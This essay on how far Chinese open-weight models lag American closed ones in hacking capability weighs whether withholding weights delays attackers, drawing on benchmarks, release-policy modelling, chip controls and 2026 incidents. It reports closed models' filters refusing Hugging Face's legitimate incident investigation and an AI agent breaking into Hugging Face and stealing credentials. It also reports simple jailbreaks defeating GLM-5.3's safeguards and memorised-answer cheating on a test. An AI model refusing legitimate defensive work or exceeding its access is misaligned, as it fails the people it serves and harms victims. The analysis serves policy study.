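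K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and K3's place on the overall scale rests on ExploitBench alone. Even so, they concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone had given it a way in. K3 may therefore be an adequate substitute for the best American models for a criminal who attacks such networks, though it is a poor substitute against a well-protected bank.

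### GLM-5.3 and the five-month claim

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. They wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a model its developer had judged too dangerous for general release "just five months earlier". They concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to trail by a safe six months in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

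The committees attribute the comparison to an unnamed American developer, which is Anthropic. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* on 29 September that models similar in ability to Mythos Preview, including GLM-5.3, had arrived. The five months run from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April to this post. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had released the weights about a month before the post, after two weeks of safety tests with selected partners. The lag between the models was therefore between four and five months.

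Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it helps that others have tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The benchmark's 41 tasks use known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns up to 16 points per task, with more points for attacks that gain more control. The table shows scores as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | CAISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Z.ai |
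|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 21.0 | |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 32.6 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | | |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | | |
| GLM-5.3 | about 61 | 52.1 | 54.4 |
| Mythos 5 | | | 78.0 |

The Kimi K3 figure comes from the joint assessment with AISI. The Japanese results and CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 appear in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three attempts at each task and counted the best, so its 61 percent does not prove that it outperforms Mythos Preview. But all three scores for GLM-5.3 are close to Mythos Preview's 57.2 percent and far above GLM-5.2's results from two months earlier, so Anthropic's comparison holds for this task.

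The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion because GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points out of 16 in its first test, well below GLM-5.2. The institute then found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. After it changed three settings that govern how the test software handles the model's reasoning, the average rose to 8.34 points. A tester who hadn't investigated the low score could have declared GLM-5.3 harmless. The institute warns that failing to find a skill under one set of conditions doesn't prove the model lacks it, since an attacker can change the conditions too.

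ExploitBench doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can break into a real computer through a browser. The Japanese institute notes that the tests run V8 without Chrome's other protections, and that the models may have seen discussions of these known flaws during training. The security firm Irregular found evidence of such recall in a different test, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code recalled from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so recall doesn't necessarily distort their comparison with GLM-5.3, but it makes all of the models look better at finding new flaws than they may be. Z.ai counters with a public list of 2,436 vulnerabilities identified in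 269 open-source projects.

GLM-5.3 looks further behind on longer attacks. Irregular gave it 13 scenarios that require several dependent steps, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec says Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, with GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier.

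The House committees are right about building exploits, where GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in under five months. They go too far if they mean hacking in general, where six months is still a reasonable estimate of the lag. Even on exploits, the lag is only a month or two shorter than the one they say has disappeared, and Mythos 5 was already ahead when GLM-5.3 appeared.

These lags all measure differences in what the models can do, which can differ from what a customer can get them to do. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full capability. That is the right comparison for a decision about publishing weights, since users could remove the safeguards themselves, but it is less useful for judging a limit on who may rent a closed model. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent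 of the time and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. An attacker with access to both might already prefer the Chinese model, regardless of the lag.

### Biology

There is much less evidence about biology, and none of these assessments gives a lag for it. When CAISI asked sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models tested, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured safeguards and gives little evidence of how much the answers would help someone.

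General science tests give some indication of what a model knows. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Mythos Preview 92.9. The gap was wider on FrontierScience, which uses problems from science olympiads, with GLM-5.2 at 74.5 percent and Mythos Preview at 83.0. A person who wants textbook knowledge can probably get it from either model. Making a pathogen also takes practical laboratory skill, which these tests do not measure. It would be a mistake to judge how much the models help with that skill from the hacking figures, since AISI specifically warns against extending its results to other fields.

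### From download to use

A lag measured to the release date ends when people can download the model, but some of them can't run it. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. CAISI ran a compressed version on rented data-centre chips that included Nvidia's H200. This version stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights alone fill about 744 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least six. In practice it needs a standard server of eight, because the text it is processing also takes up memory. Kimi K3's download is 1.56 terabytes, which would take at least twelve H200s, or two such servers. Running many copies at once, as a large criminal operation might want to, takes more.

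Most users can instead rent the model from a host at modest cost. The Japanese institute put the cost of running all 41 ExploitBench tasks with GLM-5.3 for about 74 hours at $679, according to 日本時事新聞.

A criminal who wants to use a model unmonitored needs private computing power. A company or government agency can buy a server, and a gang can rent one under a false name or hijack one. The Japanese institute cites reports of attackers placing open-weight models on hijacked cloud accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. These steps probably add days or weeks to the lag for a competent gang, but an amateur with one home computer may have to wait years to run the large models privately.

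Hardware requirements also do little to slow the growth of hacking skill. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a group that already had a server for GLM-5.2 could more than double its ExploitBench score by downloading the new weights. GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, needs less than half as much memory as the full GLM-5.3. The evaluations here tested only the full model, so it is unclear how much of the full model's hacking skill Flash keeps.

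## What a delay of several months is worth

The main reply to the futility argument is that a restriction can delay the spread of a capability even if it can't stop it. Open-weight models reach the hacking skill of the best closed models roughly five or six months later, and AISI describes that lag as preparation time for defenders who already have the closed models. In those months a software company can fix flaws that attackers can't yet exploit, and a bank can close gaps in its network. The value of the delay depends on whether defenders do these things and whether attackers have to wait.

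### Who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four options for a laboratory whose finished model would help both attackers and defenders. The laboratory can keep the model on its own servers. It can give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later, which Commey calls a defender-first window. Or it can publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards that a skilled user could remove or with hardly any.

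Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency or an organised gang, will look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds its model. Opportunistic attackers won't look for one, but their number grows when a capable model is easy to get. The defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who maintain software and run networks, often with little money.

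Sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at some rate. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one is the same every week, however long the search has lasted. Rates for separate routes add up. If a gang would need an average of a year to steal a comparable model (a rate of 1) and six months to get one from a Chinese release (a rate of 2), its combined rate is 3 and its average wait is four months.

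Commey then adds up the time each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. The total, as a share of the maximum possible, is λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes and ρ is the discount rate. Commey's standard settings are a λ of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, with a discount rate of 0.35. If the laboratory withholds the model, attackers get 73 percent of the possible access and defenders get 67 percent. Restriction gives attackers a larger share than defenders whenever attackers find substitutes faster.

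Publishing the model removes the advantage, because everyone then has it. At a later date *t*, publication makes a difference only to people who would otherwise still lack a substitute. The chance of that is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which a group obtains substitutes. At Commey's rates, the chance after one year is 39 percent for attackers and 50 percent for defenders, so if the model is equally useful to both groups, publication helps defenders more.

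Saxe made a similar complaint in June 2026, when attackers could download GLM-5.2 while Anthropic was still keeping Mythos from most defenders. But defenders could download GLM-5.2 on the same day. Commey's calculation assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, and Commey acknowledges that this leaves out events that affect everyone at once. A Chinese open release is such an event. It favours attackers only if they put the model to work sooner than defenders do, perhaps because a bank's lawyers take three months to approve Chinese software and criminals skip legal review. When Commey added such delays to the standard settings, immediate publication with safeguards beat a defender-first window only if defenders got the model working before sophisticated attackers did.

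### Why faster attackers do not justify release

Even if attackers find substitutes faster, the laboratory may still be right to withhold the model. A well-funded gang might steal a model or pay an intermediary for access, but opportunistic amateurs have almost no way to get the capability until somebody publishes it. Limiting American releases makes these amateurs wait for the next good Chinese model, even if it hardly delays the gang.

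The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, at rates of 2 and 0.5, but get five times as much use out of the model. After a year, publication has added 0.68 units of capability to attackers and 0.61 to defenders, so attackers gain more despite their faster search. Publication is also irreversible, which Commey counts as a separate drawback.

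The case for publishing is stronger when the attacker already has a substitute, as a Chinese intelligence service with its own closed model might. Commey concludes that restriction must then prevent enough misuse by others, such as criminals and amateurs who don't have that service's model, to offset what defenders lose.

### The odds of a successful head start

A defender-first window gives defenders a real head start only if they finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes. Let *m* be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *s* the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and *t* the length of the window in years. The chance of success is:

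m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose a substitute arrives after five months on average, so *s* is 2.4 a year, and the window lasts one year. Defenders who need three months on average (*m* = 4) have about a 62 percent chance of finishing in time, and those who need twelve months (*m* = 1) have about a 28 percent chance. The table gives results for other cases with the same *s*.

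| Defenders' average time | Two-week window | Three-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 61% | 91% | 92% |
| Three months | 14% | 50% | 62% |
| Twelve months | 4% | 17% | 28% |
| Three years | 1% | 6% | 11% |

Working faster helps defenders much more than extending a window that is already a year long. If the laboratory never published, defenders who need twelve months would see their chance of finishing in time rise only from 28 to 29 percent, because attackers would almost always have a substitute by then. If those defenders cut their time to three months, their chance would more than double. For a large number of similar defenders, these percentages are also the share expected to finish in time.

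The formula is too pessimistic about the timing of Chinese releases. A constant rate of 2.4 gives attackers an 18 percent chance of having a substitute within the first month, although a Chinese developer needs time to train one. If the substitute arrived after exactly five months, the chance of fixing a flaw first would rise from 62 to 81 percent for the faster defenders and from 28 to 34 percent for the slower ones. The formula also counts a fix that arrives a week late as a failure, even though it will block every later attack on that flaw.

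In other respects it is too optimistic, because Commey leaves out fixes that don't work and the possibility that one of the selected defenders leaks the model. Commey also warns that the lag between release dates is not the same as the time a particular attacker needs, so the five months used here is only a rough estimate of that time.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey compared all four policies in a computer model at 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, a defender-first window in 31.3 percent, permanent control by the developer in 18.3 percent and publication with hardly any safeguards in 6.8 percent. Commey assumed the inputs for illustration and didn't measure them, so these percentages don't measure how likely it is that publishing a real model would be right.

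The shares also depend on the range Commey allowed for each input. Permanent control was best in 7.7 percent of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones, nearly matching safeguarded publication at 33.4 percent. A reader who already favours one of these policies could find ranges that support it.

In Commey's model, whether permanent control is best depends more on how much harm amateurs would do with a published AI model than on how fast attackers find substitutes, which is what the futility argument is mostly about. Permanent control was best in 25.3 percent of cases in the quarter where attackers find substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9 percent where they find them fastest. It was best in 2.5 percent of cases where opportunistic misuse was least harmful, and in 38.2 percent where it was most harmful.

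In the standard settings, Commey assumes that removable safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. That looks too favorable to publication, because Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time with simple techniques. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that some hackers had got GLM-5.2 to explain how to bypass its own limits. An amateur can copy a trick like that without understanding it. If safeguards on published weights deter fewer people than Commey assumes, the case for withholding a dangerous model is stronger than these shares suggest.

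Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to get a substitute, how long defenders need to turn access into working protection, and how often closed models refuse legitimate security work. Three cases from 2026 give some rough evidence.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave defenders a head start of four to five months. It is the closest real case to a defender-first window, although Anthropic never planned to publish the weights afterwards. Anthropic gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations because it expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

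Mythos Preview had a capability worth delaying. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests and found that the model was a major advance at turning flaws into working attacks, though Bruce Schneier, one of the researchers behind the 2016 encryption survey, denies that it is better than other models at finding flaws.

The delay was shorter than Anthropic expected. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. The prediction was about many developers and Z.ai is only one, but a single set of published weights is enough for attackers.

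In that time, defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of these in its most important systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

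Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. After specialists had checked 1,752 of them, Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 were both real and serious. It had reported 530 to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent of those reported and about 2 percent of the estimated 3,900.

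Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. In the formula, that would give defenders a 92 percent chance of success over a year, but the average leaves out much of the work. Somebody first has to confirm the flaw, rate it and write a report, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Users then have to install the patch. Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, which could let an attacker run a convincing fake bank website. The maintainers fixed the flaw, but each device stays exposed until it gets the update.

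Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that maintainers had patched so few flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of publishing details. Anthropic says the count is low because most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, some patches appear without an announcement, and maintainers are overloaded. These reasons are plausible. The count also dates from three months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, so maintainers had probably fixed many more flaws by then. But the count is a poor basis for saying that the delay secured most open-source software.

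Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a model that was already generally available, which makes it harder to credit the restriction with the whole defensive effort. Some of that effort came from companies that looked for flaws with tools they could already get because of the publicity around Mythos.

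The other limit was that only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, even after Anthropic admitted about 150 more in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools. The 200 were well chosen, since a fix at Mozilla protects everyone who updates Firefox, but hospitals still have to repair their own badly configured networks.

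Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which gave its selected partners a much shorter head start. In a Reuters story by Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said this was the first case he knew of in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. Two weeks may be enough for a company that can patch its own code in days. But a defender who needs three months on average has a 14 percent chance of finishing within two weeks, even if no attacker finds another route.

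### The Hugging Face incident

Access to a closed model helps defenders only if the model will carry out their requests. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The agent then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Commey, OpenAI later traced most of the activity to an unreleased research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

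Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agent had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the team first tried leading closed models. The providers' filters, which couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days.

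Any estimate of a restriction's drawbacks should include cases like this. A rule against using Chinese weights would have left the team with models that refused much of the work, unless the team had an American open-weight model that was good enough.

The incident is weaker evidence for publishing the strongest American models, since the team didn't need anything better than GLM-5.2. Publishing weights also wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the main model behind it was an OpenAI model that hadn't been released in any form.

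A provider could also fix the problem without publishing anything. By May, Anthropic had a programme that lifted some safeguards for verified security professionals. Commey suggests an emergency mode for known incident responders, with strict logging, or a vetted model that a hospital or power company keeps on its own servers. Hugging Face also advises defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Nobody has measured how often those safeguards block legitimate work. Hugging Face has servers that can run GLM-5.2, but many smaller victims do not.

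### The South Korean bank breaches

South Korea's banks had months of warning about AI hacking, and attackers still got in. The breaches came to light on 30 September 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Two weeks later, the official count had reached 16 financial firms and about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Shinhan Bank said the breach affected about 25,000 of its customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89.

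*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) summarises the security firm CrowdStrike's analysis of the attacker's tools. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-made program that autonomously looks for ways into a network, and ran it mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money and may have been working alone, but the police had not ruled out an organised group.

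The attacker's identity is still too uncertain to show whether they were sophisticated or opportunistic, the distinction Commey draws. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people with no special skills hack with ease. If the attacker was an amateur, the breaches are an example of the misuse that most affects the answer in Commey's model. But someone who combined several models and hid behind a string of internet addresses may already have known quite a lot.

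A limit on publishing American weights would probably not have hindered this attacker, whose main tool and main model were both Chinese. The futility argument is right for a model no better than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

The breaches also give some idea of how slowly a large industry prepares. The Korea Times (2026) reported in July that financial companies were adopting AI security tools, and that Woori Financial Group had launched one in May to test its own systems. But network separation rules, which keep banks' internal systems apart from outside services, limited their use of AI for defence. Regulators had been discussing an exception since June and were still considering it on 8 October, after the attacks. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission admitted that the response had been inadequate even in some very basic areas. A review of 555 financial firms found security deficiencies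 at 130.

A defender that needs four months to discuss one rule is probably closer to the twelve-month row of the table than to the three-month row. The banks moved faster after the attack. Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, reports that they raised security budgets and hired specialists as demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell by about 20 trillion won in eleven days. Customers also move money for other reasons, but banks notice a fall that large. If organisations wait for an attack before they prepare, a restriction that delays the attack may also delay the preparation. The extra months are then worth less than they seem, unless a regulator sets deadlines or somebody pays for the work.

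### Defence against biological attack

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that defences against a biological attack would arrive more slowly than software fixes, which a company can send to millions of computers in a day. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, he argued that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver COVID-19 vaccines quickly, as an example.

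Under the formula, a defender-first window rarely works with a delay this short. If a biological defence takes three years on average and attackers find a substitute in five months, a one-year window succeeds 11 percent of the time. Keeping the model closed forever raises this only to 12 percent. Nobody has measured the lag for biology, and it may be longer than for hacking. But even if attackers needed a year on average, defenders would finish first only a quarter of the time.

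A few months might be enough to make progress on protections that could be ready sooner than a vaccine, such as stocks of masks. A laboratory that published its model's weights after a short head start would do so long before the slower protections were in place. To wait for those, it would have to withhold the weights for years, and so would every other laboratory with a comparable model.

A delay of months has some value even if no defence is finished, because attackers who lack the model can't use it during that time. Suppose, for illustration, that easy access to such a model adds a 1 percent chance each year of a catastrophic attack. A five-month delay then avoids about a 0.4 percent chance of such an attack. If the attack could kill millions of people, avoiding that risk could easily justify keeping one model off the internet.

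The delay ends when another developer publishes an equivalent model, and the risk then returns and lasts for as long as people keep copies and no defence is ready. In hacking, defenders can use a few months to fix many of the flaws that a particular model would find, and the fixes last, but in biology a few months mostly postpone the danger. Amodei presents the imbalance as a concern that developers should test before release, and adds that such testing would work only if it were global and included China.

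## Whether Chinese models depend on American chips and models

A delay is worth more if the substitute takes longer to arrive. The futility argument assumes that Washington cannot influence when it arrives, which is doubtful if Chinese developers rely on American inputs. If a company uses Nvidia chips or the answers of American models to train its own models, the US government or the American laboratories might cut off its supply.

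### Chips

Until November 2026, the American chip controls had a large gap. Exporters needed a licence to ship Nvidia's best chips to China, and in May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded them that they also needed one to supply Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in someone else's data centre abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that he has heard Chinese laboratories get a meaningful amount of computing power for training by skirting the controls. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reports that Moonshot is looking for more of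 Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to build a model much larger than K3.

The Bureau tried to close the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Officials will judge each application separately. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, also need a licence unless the buyer is American.

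"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can supply Chinese companies with roughly 760 of them before the rule applies. That is enough to run about 47 copies of Kimi K3, at two servers of eight chips each, but very little for training such a model. Lambert once shocked Moonshot's staff by suggesting, half joking, that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand similar chips.

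The rule counts linked data centres together, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by spreading one training run over connected sites. It could rent chips in smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, but the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, which is much harder without fast links. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, may be easier to exploit. Alibaba runs online shops as well as an AI laboratory, and officials would have to find out which of the two was using its rented chips.

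### How much the chip rule could slow Chinese releases

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to anonymous sources. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026, but one of the sources said the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Business Times notes that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November, while Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Prices can fall for other reasons, but this drop is consistent with the rule already driving Chinese customers away.

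Doubling the time between a developer's releases less than doubles its average lag behind closed models. Suppose that Moonshot releases a model every six months, and that each one matches a closed model that is five months old. Its lag grows from five months at release to eleven just before the next release, and averages eight. With a year between releases, the lag reaches seventeen months and averages eleven. This assumes that each new model still arrives only five months behind, which may be too generous to a company short of chips. But an attacker can use whichever Chinese model is newest, so a long gap at Moonshot matters less if DeepSeek or Alibaba releases a model in the meantime, and the rule has to slow most of the leading developers to have much effect.

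Defenders would gain a good deal if the average wait for a substitute rose from five months to ten. Under Commey's formula for a one-year head start, defenders who need three months would have a 76 percent chance of finishing before attackers find a substitute, up from 62 percent. For defenders who need a year, the chance would rise from 28 to 40 percent.

The effect will probably be smaller than Moonshot's estimate, which is for a complete loss of access, because the November rule on renting chips allows licences and exempts smaller rentals. The estimate also comes from unnamed people, some of whom may want the rule relaxed. Chinese developers have other ways to get chips, including smuggling and, since January 2026, a legal route. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the Bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences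 to sell chips such as the H200 to China, and now considers them case by case if the seller meets strict conditions.

Developers can also learn to do more with the chips they have. Moonshot says that changes in design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into capability. An improvement of that size would make up for losing 60 percent of a company's chips. American developers find improvements too, so a Chinese company that lost those chips would fall further behind them than if it had kept them, but it would still make progress.

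Z.ai's recent models suggest that a chip shortage can't be relied on to hold back hacking skill. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench without a new base model. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times as large. Further training also takes chips, and GLM-5.4 must have been nearly finished when the rule took effect. Still, a rule that delays a model with 3 trillion parameters may do less to delay a smaller one that is just as good at breaking into networks. Z.ai made this progress while on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which means American suppliers need a licence to sell to it.

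On the whole, the evidence suggests that chip controls would delay substitutes, mainly models that developers would have trained in 2027. It doesn't suggest that they would stop Chinese releases. Chip controls also have no effect on GLM-5.3 or any other model that people have already downloaded.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The developer needs access to the stronger model but not to its weights. American companies can therefore try to limit this kind of dependence themselves, by checking who their customers are and blocking accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Developers also can't start distilling a model until they can use it, so the copy has to come after the original.

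US officials say that Chinese developers distill American models on a large scale. Six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reported that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of secretly copying Claude Fable 5 and building a special platform to distill American models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, and that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted in this way. They added that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models, which would be another American input, sold willingly.

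Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models and credits its own innovations. The article calls the accusation technically weak and cites Lambert's objection that Fable 5 arrived too late to have contributed much to K3's training. The shutdown in June supports this objection, because it took Fable 5 offline for 18 of the 34 days between 12 June and K3's launch on 16 July, leaving Moonshot little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that other researchers complained that the officials had offered no evidence.

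Lambert's point about timing is a good answer to Kratsios but a weaker one to the committees, because Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models, or OpenAI's, over a much longer period. Lambert also argues more broadly that K3 is so strong that distillation can have played only a relatively small part. The head of Arena, a company that ranks models, similarly told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

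In *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says he thinks distillation from Claude, probably in large part from Fable, clearly contributed to K3 but is far from the whole explanation. K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index of general capability falls exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models, and Mowshowitz doubts that K3 is much better in practice than expected for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If so, there is no sudden jump for distillation to explain. But distillation may have contributed to the trend itself, since developers could have been doing it all along.

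K3's weaknesses are also ambiguous evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* points out that K3 does much worse at hacking and mathematics than its scores on popular tests would suggest, and that this could be a sign of distillation. A distilled model might learn to handle the kinds of request it was trained on without gaining the underlying skill. But a developer that concentrated on programming and put less effort into hacking would get a similar pattern without distilling another model.

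The best evidence that distillation matters is the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which was due in November 2026 and didn't appear. One of the people who spoke to The Business Times said that American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The safeguards wouldn't have delayed Z.ai if it could have done just as well without American outputs. This is one anonymous person's account of one company, and it doesn't cover K3, but it doesn't depend on guessing a model's origins from its test scores.

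Distillation therefore looks like a real help to at least some Chinese developers, though probably a smaller one than the House committees believe. That supports tighter checks by the American companies and perhaps the penalties for fraud that officials have threatened. These measures may do less to keep Chinese models from gaining hacking skills, because a closed model that refuses to write attack code gives a distiller few examples to learn from. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but Anthropic had given only about 200 organisations access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai can hardly have learned this from it directly unless somebody with access passed on its answers. Z.ai might have learned from other American models, but it probably also found its own way to train this skill.

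### American open models and published research

The Chinese laboratories that started by building on Llama saved the time needed to train a model from scratch. If Meta had kept Llama closed, some of them would have taken longer to produce anything useful. It is harder to say how much this head start helped the models of 2026.

Chinese companies now have much less to gain from American open-weight models. Lambert considers K3 the strongest open model released by July 2026, and places Inkling, the first model from the American startup Thinking Machines, in a lower class. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models, but Scientific American notes that these are not their best. A Chinese company with a leading model of its own has little reason to start again from a weaker American one. Smaller Chinese companies may still find American weights useful, but they don't release the strongest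 open models.

The leading developers still use published research. K3 includes a component called Kimi Delta Attention, which changes how the model keeps track of a long text. It resembles Gated DeltaNet, a design published in late 2024 that drew on an earlier one called Mamba. Lambert says academics did much of the work on these ideas, which reached the largest models in under two years. Ai2, an American research institute, used Gated DeltaNet in its Olmo Hybrid model. Nvidia's Nemotron models mix in a design closer to Mamba, and Alibaba's Qwen team has switched to a related design.

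Restricting this exchange would be difficult and would hurt American developers, because ideas also flow from China to the United States. Moonshot, for example, described Kimi Delta Attention in a paper that anyone can read. A limit on publishing weights wouldn't stop the exchange, because a developer can learn a design from a paper and train its own model.

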